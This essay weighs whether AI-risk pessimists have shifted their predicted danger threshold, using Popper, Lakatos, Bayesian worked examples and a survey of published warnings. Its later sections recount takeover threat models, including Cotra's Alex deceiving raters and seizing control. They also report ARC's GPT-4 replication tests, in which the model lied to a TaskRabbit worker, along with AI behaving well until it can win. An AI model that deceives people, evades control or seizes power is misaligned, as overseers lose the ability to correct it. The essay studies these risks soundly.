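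Clymer and colleagues also give a reason for Anthropic's change of threshold, though they don't present it as one. They worry about AI agents that copy themselves onto the internet and then keep improving themselves, becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years. On this account, much of the danger of an escaped AI depends on whether it can do AI research. That would justify giving less weight to replication alone and more to research ability.

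### What language models showed

The learning defence needs something that pessimists learned. The best candidate is that abilities they once expected to arrive together have arrived separately.

Yudkowsky used to picture intelligence as a single ladder. Slate Star Codex explained his view that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense by any objective measure, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. *Superintelligence FAQ* gave an illustrative timeline in which computers were as smart as a chimpanzee in 2035, a village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. On this ladder, a machine that could hold a fluent conversation would be roughly level with people at everything else too, and superintelligence would be only a few years away. Anyone who believed this had good reason to treat fluent language or the ability to write working software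 as a sign that the danger was close.

Language models developed differently, and could discuss long pieces of work years before they could complete them. In 2023 they could already write fluent prose and useful code, but according to Chan and colleagues, the AI research tasks they could complete took a human expert only seconds. The best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days.

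AI also learned early what people want. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, remarks in the discussion under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* that people in the field no longer really expect AI to misunderstand its instructions like the monkey's paw, the charm in a horror story that grants wishes in ruinous ways. The concern now is whether AI will act on what it understands. AI began to pursue goals in a sustained way later. Early chatbots answered a question and stopped, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack pursued an aim well beyond the task they had been given.

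The feedback loop supports the learning defence. Someone who simply feared "human-level AI" now has to say which of its abilities makes it dangerous, and the loop is a reason for choosing AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that language and science may have been critical thresholds for our ancestors but needn't be for AIs, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

But pessimists who accept that abilities arrive separately can't assume that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything needed to overpower us. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence, although the AI industry treats superintelligence as almost the default next step. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in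 general. They add that AI research gives quick, clear feedback, whereas biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

### Before and after

Defenders argue that a long run of safe years should count for little, citing Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between the time before AI can overpower us and the time after. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, argues that developers can safely test only an AI that would fail if it tried to take over, so the tests can't show what it would do if it had a realistic chance of succeeding.

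In their example, you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick an AI into thinking it has a real chance to take power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI dumb enough to fall for this is not the AI that matters. They allow that a good enough theory of how AI minds work might predict what an AI would do with a real chance, but nobody could fully test it beforehand. And if AIs build smarter successors, the minds that researchers studied will differ from those that end up with the power.

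If they are right, everyone should expect AI to be safe below the threshold. An AI that shares our aims will behave well because it wants to, and a competent AI that doesn't share them will behave well because rebellion would fail. Safe years below the threshold therefore shouldn't make pessimists less confident, but they shouldn't make them more confident either, so the argument answers one objection to the pessimists' view without giving a reason to believe it.

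Barnett and colleagues reply that power grows gradually. Besides Microsoft, they give the example of people genetically engineering their descendants to be smarter. After many generations the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have many chances along the way to notice problems and correct them. They say this is already happening with AI, since OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it, without finding a grand solution.

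Barak applies the point to Bob, arguing that in reality there will be many generations of Bobs working in real jobs, first as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as mayor of a town and governor of a province. The disaster would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects increasingly large failures along the way, and thinks that if it ends badly, it will be because people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

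Yudkowsky answers in the same discussion that the gap is between failures you can learn from and failures that kill the observer, and that even if the transition is smooth, lessons from the first kind still have to apply to the second. Harms compares the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Humanity already has spacecraft and relevant experience, but it gets only one real attempt to deflect the asteroid because a miss would be final.

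This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress gives us several tries, but it doesn't show that the one try will probably fail. Another participant in the discussion observes that conditions can be new without being different in any way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try but thinks earlier experiments and failures can teach us something about it. Harms claims only that what they teach won't be enough.

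The two sides disagree mainly about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will still hold for stronger AI, and about how long they will have to learn it. The time available depends partly on what automating AI research does to the pace of progress. Barak's confidence rests partly on that pace. He notes that the length of task AI can complete was growing about fourfold a year, which should leave a useful interval between an AI that matches a top hacker and one that matches the best-equipped state. The middle range that Barnett and colleagues expect also has to last long enough for repairs. It probably will if the loop fades. If the loop accelerates, the time between generations of AI will shrink, and AI systems will be doing much of the repair work themselves. Someone who thinks that ordinary testing has worked well up to now can therefore consistently put the danger threshold at the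 automation of AI research.

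## When a changed prediction is learning and when it is an excuse

Anyone whose prediction fails can say they learned something from the failure. Nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain two failed predictions by supposing there was an unseen body, and this worked only once. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what the theory predicted. Another unseen body would also have explained this, but no one found one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), astronomers knew about the discrepancy for decades and kept Newton's theory until Einstein's came along.

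Neither repair was an excuse, because each gave people something to look for. A pessimist who moves the danger threshold to automated AI research needs to do the same.

### Popper: a theory has to take risks

The philosopher Karl Popper became interested in this problem in Vienna in 1919. He noticed that admirers of the psychologists Freud and Adler could explain anything anyone did. *Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1962) gives the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. According to Adler's theory, both men acted out of feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory, by contrast, could have failed. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and photographs of a 1919 eclipse could have shown that it doesn't.

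Popper concluded that an observation supports a theory only if it could have contradicted the theory, and that people have to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. He said that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but that doing so lowers or destroys its scientific standing. Critics who say pessimists have shifted the goalposts are accusing them of rescuing their theory in this way.

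But scientists adjust their assumptions all the time, as they did with Neptune. Popper eventually accepted this and objected only to changes whose sole purpose is to save a theory from refutation. To apply that test, critics have to guess at motives, which people hide from others and often from themselves. It is easier to check what the revised theory predicts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he required revisions to be aimed at new predictions that could turn out false.

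Popper also saw that a prediction can influence the event it predicts. He named this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus to kill his father. A warning about AI can instead help prevent the harm it predicts, because a company that believes it may take precautions. If AI passes a threshold without causing harm, a pessimist can therefore say that the threshold was dangerous and the safeguards worked. This is a fair reply if somebody can identify the safeguards and show what they stopped. Otherwise, a pessimist could give the same reply every time AI passed a threshold without harm, and it would explain as little as Adler's account of the two men.

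### Lakatos: a revision has to predict something new

Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's in London, thought refutation alone was a poor reason to drop a theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he points out that every theory conflicts with some observations from the start, so scientists who dropped every refuted theory would have none left. If Galle had not seen Neptune, astronomers could have kept Newton's theory by blaming the atmosphere or an asteroid belt blocking the view.

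Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories rather than a single one. Researchers hold on to a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, they change the surrounding assumptions, which he called the "protective belt". A revision is progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the failure.

"New" here means that neither the old version of the theory nor its rivals predicted it. Halley used Newton's theory to predict, decades ahead, when and where a comet would return, and it came back on time. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, they explained the failures afterwards.

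The pessimists' hard core is the claim that AI much more capable than people will probably escape human control. Their view of which capability makes escape possible belongs to the protective belt. Lakatos would therefore allow a pessimist to move the threshold and keep the core, as long as the move leads to new predictions.

Suppose a pessimist reasons that AI now writes software without doing much harm, so the danger must lie further on. This pessimist has predicted nothing except what has already happened. A pessimist who moves the threshold because of the feedback loop in AI research has to make two predictions, either of which could turn out false. The first is that AI progress will speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The second is that AI that can copy itself, but can't do research, will do limited damage.

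METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is modest support for the account based on the loop, because Naam's estimate is also consistent with a speed-up. The finding supports the pessimists' belt but doesn't test their core, since someone can accept that AI is automating AI research and still expect people to stay in control. To support the core, pessimists would have to correctly predict something about control that optimists did not expect.

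Lakatos set no deadline for judging a line of research, because he thought one could degenerate for years and then recover. On that view, nobody could have known in October 2024 whether Anthropic's new threshold was an improvement. A pessimist could abuse this patience. But Lakatos also held that scientists should not drop a theory until they have a better one, so critics need to offer an alternative. Barnett and colleagues propose that AI will cause visible problems and people will fix them as they go. If AI development goes that way for long enough, their theory should gain support at the pessimists' expense.

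### The same test for people who redefine intelligence

Some people who doubt that AI is intelligent also change their test whenever AI passes it. For example, they thought common-sense questions tested something essential about understanding until language models could answer them. The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* uses Lakatos to separate good revisions from bad ones. It compares a good revision to reaching a false summit, where climbers get to what looked like the top and see a higher peak behind it.

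The essay's example of a good revision is the work of François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and built the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. At the time, the best AI systems scored about 5%, while people solved nearly all the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model reached about 80% in late 2024. A harder version came out in early 2025, and the best models took about a year to approach human scores on it. The third version, released in March 2026, requires AI to explore an unfamiliar environment and set its own goals. Leading models scored below 1% on it that spring.

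*Summits and Goalposts* counts this series as progressive because each version specifies in advance what the next ability would look like. That is better than changing the standard in conversation. But a low first score on a new version proves little, since the designers can choose puzzles that current models fail. Chollet's definition faces a riskier test outside the puzzles. If the puzzles measure an ability that matters, AI that fails them should also struggle with other work that needs the same ability. If it does that work well anyway, that is evidence against the definition.

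Someone who answers each AI success with "that isn't real intelligence", and offers no new test, is making an excuse. Even someone with a good new test should be more confident that AI is intelligent than they were before it passed the old one, if they used to think that passing would be a sign of intelligence.

People can also discover a standard they had been using without knowing it. The essay describes a seminar on friendship with chatbots, where a student who had human friends known only online realised they had all assumed they would meet if one of them travelled near another. Past behaviour supports this, because a friend who came to town without getting in touch would have caused hurt even if chatbots had never existed. Pessimists who say they always had AI research in mind can look for similar evidence, such as old decisions about what to study or fund that make sense only if AI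 research already worried them more than other capabilities did.

### How much confidence should survive

A pessimist whose prediction fails also has to decide how confident to remain. Suppose one thinks there is a 50% chance that one of five capabilities is dangerous and a 50% chance that none is. AI research is the last of the five. AI then reaches the first four, and nothing happens.

We can represent these beliefs as 100 equally likely worlds. In 50 of them, none of the capabilities is dangerous. If the pessimist spread the other 50 evenly across the five capabilities, each is the dangerous one in 10 worlds. Four capabilities have passed without disaster, which rules out 40 worlds and leaves 60. AI research is dangerous in 10 of those 60, so the probability that some capability is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 16.7%, while the probability that AI research is the dangerous one has risen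 from 10% to 16.7%.

A pessimist who suspected AI research from the beginning might have assigned 40 worlds to it and only 2.5 to each of the other capabilities. Passing those others without incident rules out just 10 worlds. AI research is dangerous in 40 of the remaining 90, so the total danger falls only to 44.4%.

A capability may also be dangerous even though nothing has happened yet, perhaps because the AI has not had an opportunity to use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing has happened so far after a dangerous threshold was crossed. With the even spread, the thresholds crossed without incident now rule out only 20 worlds. Of the remaining 80, 30 are dangerous, so the total falls to 37.5%.

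| Belief at the start | Total danger, before and after four quiet passings | Danger at AI research, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, spread evenly | 50% → 16.7% | 10% → 16.7% |
| 50%, mostly on AI research | 50% → 44.4% | 40% → 44.4% |
| 50%, spread evenly, harm may be delayed | 50% → 37.5% | 10% → 12.5% |
| 95%, spread evenly | 95% → 79.2% | 19% → 79.2% |

The total falls in every row, so a pessimist who moves the threshold honestly should end up less worried overall. How much less depends on what the pessimist believed beforehand. In this example, the total would stay at exactly 50% only if the pessimist had given the first four capabilities no chance of being dangerous, in which case they were never danger thresholds. Other evidence could raise the total again, but the pessimist would have to say what it was.

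In the last row, a very confident pessimist drops from 95% to 79%. This is a real concession, but the pessimist will still call for the same drastic precautions, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether they have learned anything.

The possibility of delayed harm is a legitimate reason to stay worried, but a poor reason to move the danger threshold to the automation of AI research. In the third row, the dangerous capability is one that AI already has in 20 of the 30 dangerous worlds, and it is AI research in only 10. A pessimist who relies on delay should therefore be twice as worried about what AI can already do as about AI research.

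Most people find this sort of reasoning hard. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked 61 students about a lost letter that has an 80% chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Only 12 students saw that one chance falls while the other rises. In about a third of the answers, students left the chance for the whole desk unchanged. A pessimist makes the same mistake by moving the predicted danger to a later threshold without becoming any less confident in it. In nearly another third, students left the chance for each drawer unchanged. A critic makes this mistake by accepting the pessimist's list of five thresholds but denying that passing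 the earlier ones without disaster makes the last more likely to be the dangerous one.

Soares set a version of the puzzle as an exercise in *Sock-dresser search*. Your socks start with an 80% chance of being in a dresser with eight drawers. After you find six drawers empty, the chance that the socks are in the dresser falls to 50%.

The estimated danger from automating AI research rises in these examples only because the pessimist assumes that at most one of the five capabilities is dangerous. Another pessimist might treat each capability as a separate gamble with the same unknown odds. Each capability that arrived without harm would then be a sign that the odds are better than feared, and the estimated danger from automating AI research would fall along with the total. So a pessimist who says that the earlier safe results make AI research more worrying needs a reason to think the danger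 is concentrated in one capability, such as the feedback loop in AI research.

### Predicting the end without the path

The calculation works only for pessimists who gave the earlier capabilities some chance of being dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say they predict endpoints, not pathways, so they could reply that they never made predictions about the earlier milestones. Barnett objected in 2024 that this approach reverses the usual pattern in forecasting, where the near future is easier to predict than the distant future.

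One defender pointed out that we can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Barnett answered that this compares a long-run average with a particular day's weather. A fairer comparison is between the climate of 2100 and the climate of 2040. The analogy ends up helping the critics because, as another critic added, anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 almost always has forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too.

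The defender then offered the Gulf Stream as an example of an endpoint that is easier to predict than the middle. If it will almost certainly collapse by 2095, but could do so at any time before then, we can be surer about its state in 2100 than in 2040. The example works, but a radioactive atom is a clearer one. If its half-life is one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour.

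We know the half-life, however, because physicists have measured the decay of many similar atoms. Nobody has watched other civilisations build superintelligence, so we are more like someone who has a single unfamiliar atom and has heard an argument that it is radioactive. Each minute without a decay is then a small reason to think that the atom is stable, or at least has a long half-life.

Defenders often use a chess analogy. You can't predict the moves that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will make against you, but you can predict that it will win. Barnett objected that this assumes a contest between two sides, one of them an AI that wants to win, and leaves it unclear what winning would mean outside chess. The analogy does support one part of the pessimists' case, that if an AI far more capable than people were working against us, we should expect to lose even if we couldn't say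 how. But it gives no reason to expect an AI to work against us, since Stockfish plays to win because its programmers built it to.

Another participant recalled that Leonardo da Vinci inferred from birds that people could fly, even though he was wrong about what a flying machine would look like. Similarly, human intelligence shows that intelligence is physically possible, and nothing suggests that ours is the maximum. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he disagreed with people who put the chance of doom above 80%, an estimate that the example of birds can't support.

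The critics themselves used the analogy of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer can usually say where in the sky it will appear before impact, though perhaps not what colour it is. This analogy sets the fairest standard of those offered, because it requires only predictions that follow from the theory. Pessimists don't have to know which company will be ahead next year, but they should be able to derive predictions about today's systems from their theory of how training gives AI its aims.

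Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the danger will stay hidden until it is too late, because an AI has no reason to reveal its aims before it can win. That might be true, but they would then need some other strong evidence that the danger exists.

### Whether one theory can be unfalsifiable by itself

Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose scenario for the years up to 2026 held up well, thinks many critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If the pessimists' and optimists' theories predict the same things until it is too late to act, observation can't decide between them, and the optimists' theory is just as unfalsifiable. Critics may still prefer the optimists' theory for other reasons, but they can't reject the pessimists' theory merely because nobody can test it.

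Kokotajlo prefers to use falsifiability to judge people. He contrasts good forecasters, who look for questions on which they disagree with others and are willing to bet on them, with fortune tellers, who avoid such questions. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares's institute did better at this than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's own views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions.

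Another participant replied that one of two rival claims can be easier to refute than the other. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute "Jesus will not come again", but if he didn't, "Jesus will come again" could still be true. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who thought Jesus might return tomorrow should become slightly less confident that he will ever return if the day passes without him.

The reply uses Popper's definition, under which a theory is falsifiable if an observation could contradict it outright, whereas Kokotajlo asks whether an observation should change how confident we are. Both points apply to AI. A catastrophe would refute the optimists in a single day, but a year without trouble can only weaken the pessimists' theory, and only to the extent that they expected trouble that year. By Popper's definition, the optimists are taking the greater risk of being proved wrong, and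 they deserve some credit for it.

However, Kokotajlo's definition fits Barnett's complaint better, because Barnett asked for novel predictions. Pessimists can't make one until optimists have also said what they expect.

### Arguments that nobody can test yet

Experiment and theory may both be unable to settle some claims about extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask how anyone could find out whether almost any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true.

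A direct experiment is out of the question unless we already know that the hypothesis is false. Even indirect experiments usually require building more powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. That leaves theoretical models, and a model is useful only if it contains whatever the argument depends on. If someone argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the matter. Kovarik and colleagues work out what a model would need in order to test a typical argument for extinction:

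- The model can't simply label one action "help" and another "harm", because the difficulty of specifying what people value is part of the argument.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in the modelled world.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around the restrictions that people place on it, such as manipulating people, copying itself or disabling the restrictions.

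The model must also be an honest attempt to describe reality, and experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy in it to prove anything. Nobody can do that for the real world, which has every feature on the list. Mathematicians can solve some versions of poker, but those games don't include extinction as a possible outcome. Each added feature makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current science might be unable to detect the risk of extinction, whether or not it is real.

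Their argument concerns AI with unlimited power to pursue its goals, which may never exist. They also suggest that researchers could break the problem into parts and study each one. Much of the case for treating automated AI research as the threshold can be studied this way. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up AI research and look for sabotage by AI agents. They may still be unable to test the last step, whether an AI that could overpower us would kill everyone.

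A claim that nobody can test now may still be true. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody could detect the shift until 1838. Popper denied that his criterion separated truth from falsehood, and thought that an untestable idea could be important and later become testable.

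If nothing we can observe bears on whether superintelligent AI would kill us, then we have no evidence that it would spare us either. High confidence should arouse suspicion, whether the person is sure of disaster or of safety.

Predictions of extinction are also hard to judge because nobody would be left to record that one had come true. Suppose a pessimist correctly gives each of four capabilities a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity then has about a two-thirds chance of surviving all four. Anyone who survives to check the pessimist's record will find four warnings and no disaster, just as they would if all four capabilities had been harmless. A record of warnings without a disaster is therefore not enough to show that the warnings were foolish.

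Survival is still evidence, though. Falk and colleagues discuss a Graham Greene story in which a rich man invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers, telling them five contain a large cheque and the sixth a bomb. The bomb may be a hoax. If a guest starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, and five crackers turn out to be safe, the chance that the last one will explode is one in seven. The chance would be the same if the bomb were big enough to kill everyone at the party, because the guests would still be less likely to have survived that long if it were real.

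Also, pessimists can use the lack of witnesses as an excuse only when they predict extinction. If an AI escaped human control and killed thousands of people, or took over a country's computer systems and could not be removed, many people would still be alive to record that the pessimists had been right. A pessimist who expects disasters of that size before extinction has made a prediction that others can check.

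## What pessimists predicted at each capability

Critics who say the danger threshold has moved repeatedly mostly give no names or dates. But the best-known warnings about AI are published, so readers can check which capability each writer named, what the writer expected to follow, and whether AI has reached that capability as of December 2026.

### Warnings about machines that improve themselves

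In 1951 Alan Turing said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He added that we would feel greatly humbled even if we could keep the machines subservient by switching off their power at strategic moments. He called this a new danger but didn't tie it to any particular ability.

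I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

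Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) set the bar higher, at a machine that far surpasses us at all intellectual work. He famously argued that it could design still better machines. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* draws attention to two points that people often leave out. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, and he assumed that it would be docile enough to tell us how to control it. By 1998 he had gone from optimism to pessimism about the same capability, and said in autobiographical notes that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

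Yudkowsky at first feared nanotechnology rather than AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes the risks of AI seriously, reviewed his old forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, by 2010. He thought people would almost certainly misuse it and might destroy the planet, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first as the remedy.

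Yudkowsky (2001) also warned, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, that AI might improve far past the human level very quickly, and that the future of humanity depended on making it friendly. He applied this to every AI that could make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far it advanced beyond that point, but he didn't say that an AI that had only just learned to plan would cause a catastrophe.

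He gave a much more specific threshold in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he expected a sudden jump once AI understood how to do AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He expected "the real FOOM" at that point, using the debate's nickname for an AI very rapidly making itself far more intelligent.

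He allowed that the process might start earlier. An AI that was improving itself so slowly that its next changes would take fifty years might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. With perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power, it could find improvements faster, and each improvement would have a larger effect because it would run on more machines.

Nine days later, Yudkowsky listed his positions in a post that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He thought AI would reach the critical point by the time it was slightly superhuman and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably considerably earlier. He said his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years rather than a week. Hanson answered that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that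 a project could keep its work secret for two years.

Hanson also doubted that the loop would be strong enough. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team pioneered the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need not only a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community.

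In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this threshold the "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own actions, rather than people's work on it, mainly drive its further improvement. He thought progress might then become explosive, because each gain in ability would add to the effort going into the next one. He described existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of superintelligence, which would come after the crossover.

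Bostrom also imagined a scenario for the years before superintelligence. AI would spread and have occasional accidents, but smarter systems would have fewer of them. Doomsayers would repeatedly predict disaster and be wrong, until everyone concluded that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion turns out to be wrong when an AI becomes smart enough to behave well as a strategy. Bostrom thus anticipated something like the charge of moving the goalposts nine years before Andreessen's essay. But people could also use his scenario to excuse any number of failed warnings, since its doomsayers are wrong every time except the last.

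In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, chose the automation of science as his threshold in a series of blog posts called *The Most Important Century*. He defined PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thought it could produce explosive progress, and might be very dangerous if it developed aims of its own. He gave PASTA a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

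In her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, his colleague Ajeya Cotra described how the danger could come about. In her scenario, a company trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer work by rewarding it when people rate the results highly. Alex learns to do whatever gets high ratings, which sometimes means deceiving people. The company then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, including AI research. Progress becomes too fast for people to follow, they can no longer check the work, and seizing control becomes Alex's best way to achieve its goals.

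Cotra assumed that AI companies were racing one another and would fix only the problems that showed up in ordinary use. Her prediction depended on these assumptions, so a company that took strong precautions could avoid the outcome without proving her wrong.

### Warnings about particular models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in fluent English. It published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI's stated fear was that people would misuse GPT-2, not that the model might escape human control, though people still cite it as the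 model that was supposedly too dangerous to release.

The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was more alarming. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause would have applied to any more powerful system. The signatories asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with untruth, automate away all the jobs, and develop minds that might eventually replace us. They also asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not say how likely this was or at what level of ability it might happen.

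Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. The letter discussed AI that could compete with people, but he wrote in *Time* that the issue was what happens once AI is smarter than they are. He expected that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built such an AI under present conditions. He also wrote that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He therefore did not name GPT-4's successors as the point of catastrophe, but his view is harder to test because it may be impossible to tell whether AI has passed such a threshold.

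Before GPT-4 came out, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could replicate autonomously. ARC let early versions run code, plan and delegate work to copies of themselves, then tried them on parts of the task, such as setting up a language model on a new server, running a phishing attack and hiding their traces. In one much-quoted test, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, though it hadn't been able to fine-tune them for the task. It wanted developers to check later models carefully for this ability, but it did not predict that a model able to replicate would cause a disaster.

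### The record in one table

| Who and when | Capability named | What they said would follow | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A machine that can design a better machine | An explosion, ending in Utopia or extermination | Partly: AI does much of the work, with people |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far better than anyone at all intellectual work | Ever better machines, and safety if the first is docile | No |
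| Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI that makes real-world plans, and everything beyond it | Humanity's future depends on making it friendly | Yes, at the low end |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that can do AI theory, or possibly something less | A sudden explosion, fatal by default | Disputed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI that mainly drives its own improvement | Possibly explosive progress, with catastrophe a plausible result of superintelligence | Disputed |
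| OpenAI, 2019 | Fluent text from GPT-2 | Possible misuse by people | Yes |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that automates science | Explosive progress and possible catastrophe | No |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI scientists doing research in large numbers | Takeover likely without specific countermeasures | Not fully: people still direct the research |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Possible loss of control, among other harms | Yes |
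| ARC, 2023 | Autonomous replication | A reason for careful testing | GPT-4 fell short; later agents can do parts of it |

### The prediction that comes closest to having failed

AI has clearly passed three of the points in the table: making real-world plans, writing as fluently as GPT-2, and exceeding GPT-4. None of the people who named these points said that catastrophe would probably follow. The critics' historical claim is true only if somebody made that prediction, and these texts contain no example of it.

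The signatories of the pause letter raised the risk of losing control of our civilisation when they asked for a pause on the next generation of models, and several generations have followed. Because they gave no probabilities, nobody can calculate how much less confident they should be now. People who want governments and companies to act on a danger should say roughly how large they think it is.

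Yudkowsky's 2008 statements are a harder case. He wrote that the critical point would come no later than when AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory. Today's models can write a competent textbook on AI, and no intelligence explosion has followed. He also argued that many AIs would be able to do AI theory only if takeoff had been delayed until then, and he expected it to start sooner, in a single system. In the comments under *Hard Takeoff*, he added that a self-improving AI would improve either too slowly to matter much or too fast for people to keep up, because the range in between was so narrow. In 2026, AI does a good deal of AI research at several competing companies, and METR estimates a speed-up of about a factor of two at one of them, which is well within the range he thought unlikely.

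He has a reasonable defence. He wrote of AI that does theory as human researchers do, finding new ideas as well as explaining old ones, and no model has yet replaced Anthropic's researchers. He forecast very slow or very fast progress for AI that improves itself, but people still do part of that work. Agents that break into other companies' computers fulfil only half of his story about the poorly defended internet, because he expected an explosion only if the AI was already improving itself.

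He had also considered that many AIs might trade improvements with one another. He thought people would lose in that case too, because they would be like a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology. He made all these qualifications in the original posts, so he didn't invent them afterwards.

Somebody who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would be surprised by how gradual AI progress has been in the last few years. One reader commented under *Hard Takeoff* that if the intelligence explosion had to wait until AI could rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. So far that reader has been closer to right. Yudkowsky's threshold may still be correct, but his expectation of a sudden jump from obscurity deserves less confidence than it had in 2008.

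The table covers published texts, whose writers mostly chose their words carefully. Interviews and social media posts may well contain cruder predictions. If a critic finds that a named person predicted disaster from a chatbot and later predicted it from automated research with the same confidence, the critic will have a good case that this person shifted the goalposts.

### AI research is one of the oldest thresholds

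Good wrote about machines that design better machines in 1959, sixty years before GPT-2, but someone who began following AI in 2023 could easily think that automated AI research is the latest in a series of fears. The letter about GPT-4's successors and the tests for replication came that spring, and Anthropic added AI research to its policy the following year.

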